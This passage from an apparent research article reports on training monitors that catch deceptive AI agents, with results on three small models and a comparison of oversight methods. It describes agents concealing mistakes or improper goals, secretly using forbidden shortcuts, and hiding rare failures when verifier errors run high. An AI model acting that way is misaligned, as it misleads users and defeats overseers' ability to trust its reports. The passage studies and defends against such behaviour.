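The penalty must also exceed what the agent gains from being overestimated, after allowing for the verifier's errors. Li and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, and at least one of the truly best policies is honest, then every equilibrium has an accurate monitor and an honest agent. In an equilibrium, the monitor's reports are the best possible for every record, and the agent cannot do better against that monitor. They acknowledge that whether training reaches an equilibrium in practice is an open problem.

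They tested the method on three small models with up to 8 billion parameters. In a role-playing task, a user asked the agent about a mistake it had made or an improper goal it had pursued. In the other two tasks, answering questions and shopping online, the agent had access to forbidden shortcuts. The table compares the trained monitor's results with the best result from any alternative, including the untrained model and a monitor that did not learn.

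| Model | Deceptive role-play answers | Questions answered without the shortcut | Purchases made without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% → 6% | 21% → 38% | 17% → 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% → 9% | 28% → 47% | 16% → 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 7% | 38% → 47% | 81% → 86% |

On average, deception fell by 26.0 percentage points, and honest success rose by 15.3 points on questions and 39.8 on shopping. Most of the average gain on shopping came from the two smaller models. For the largest agent, a monitor with 3 billion parameters worked about as well as one the same size as the agent, which is encouraging for developers who expect their systems to become more capable than their overseers.

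Much of the improvement was in rule-following, though. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents used the forbidden shortcut on almost every question but concealed it on only 5–15% of them. Role-playing tests honesty more directly. In that test, a language model counted the deceptive answers, and its judgments matched people's on 93% of a sample of 480.

The result depended on the verifier's reliability. One of its checks was a simple text search to confirm that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record. Without this check, the verifier accepted half of the false claims, and the agent kept using the shortcut almost every time. With all the checks in place, Li and colleagues estimated ε at between 0.18c and 0.49c for three verifiers, with the highest estimate just inside the limit.

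But they calculated those figures from average error rates, and the theorem applies only if the limit holds for every possible record and claim. The best verifier wrongly rejected 9% of true claims. If those rejections all concerned one rare kind of failure, ε would be far above c/2 and the agent could hide that kind of failure without a penalty.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What it must know that the rater does not | What happens to report B |
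|---|---|---|
| Variable β | Which choices probably came from a bias | Approvals count for less if the judge can recognise the mistake |
| Error-rate correction | How often raters accept failures and reject successes, for the current policy | The estimated success rate improves, but B still earns as much as C |
| Penalty for false beliefs | The facts, and what the rater came to believe | B loses reward compared with an honest report |
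| Trained monitor | The full record, and whether the evidence in it supports a claim | B loses reward if the log shows the error and the verifier accepts the claim |

Error rates are the easiest of these to obtain, because a random audit can supply them, but they cannot distinguish one clean report from another. The monitor and the penalty for false beliefs can, because they use information about each piece of work. The penalty that made the simulated prosecutor invent less evidence could too, because it relied on an auditor with the full list of evidence. Rewarding a model's own majority answer needs no such information, but it ignores the rater and fails when the model is consistently wrong.

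The monitor looks most practical for software agents, because their actions usually leave a log and a verifier can check a quotation from the log without knowing how to do the job. It is much less useful for a difficult proof, because the whole proof is already visible and a verifier that cannot follow the argument cannot tell a real gap from an invented one.
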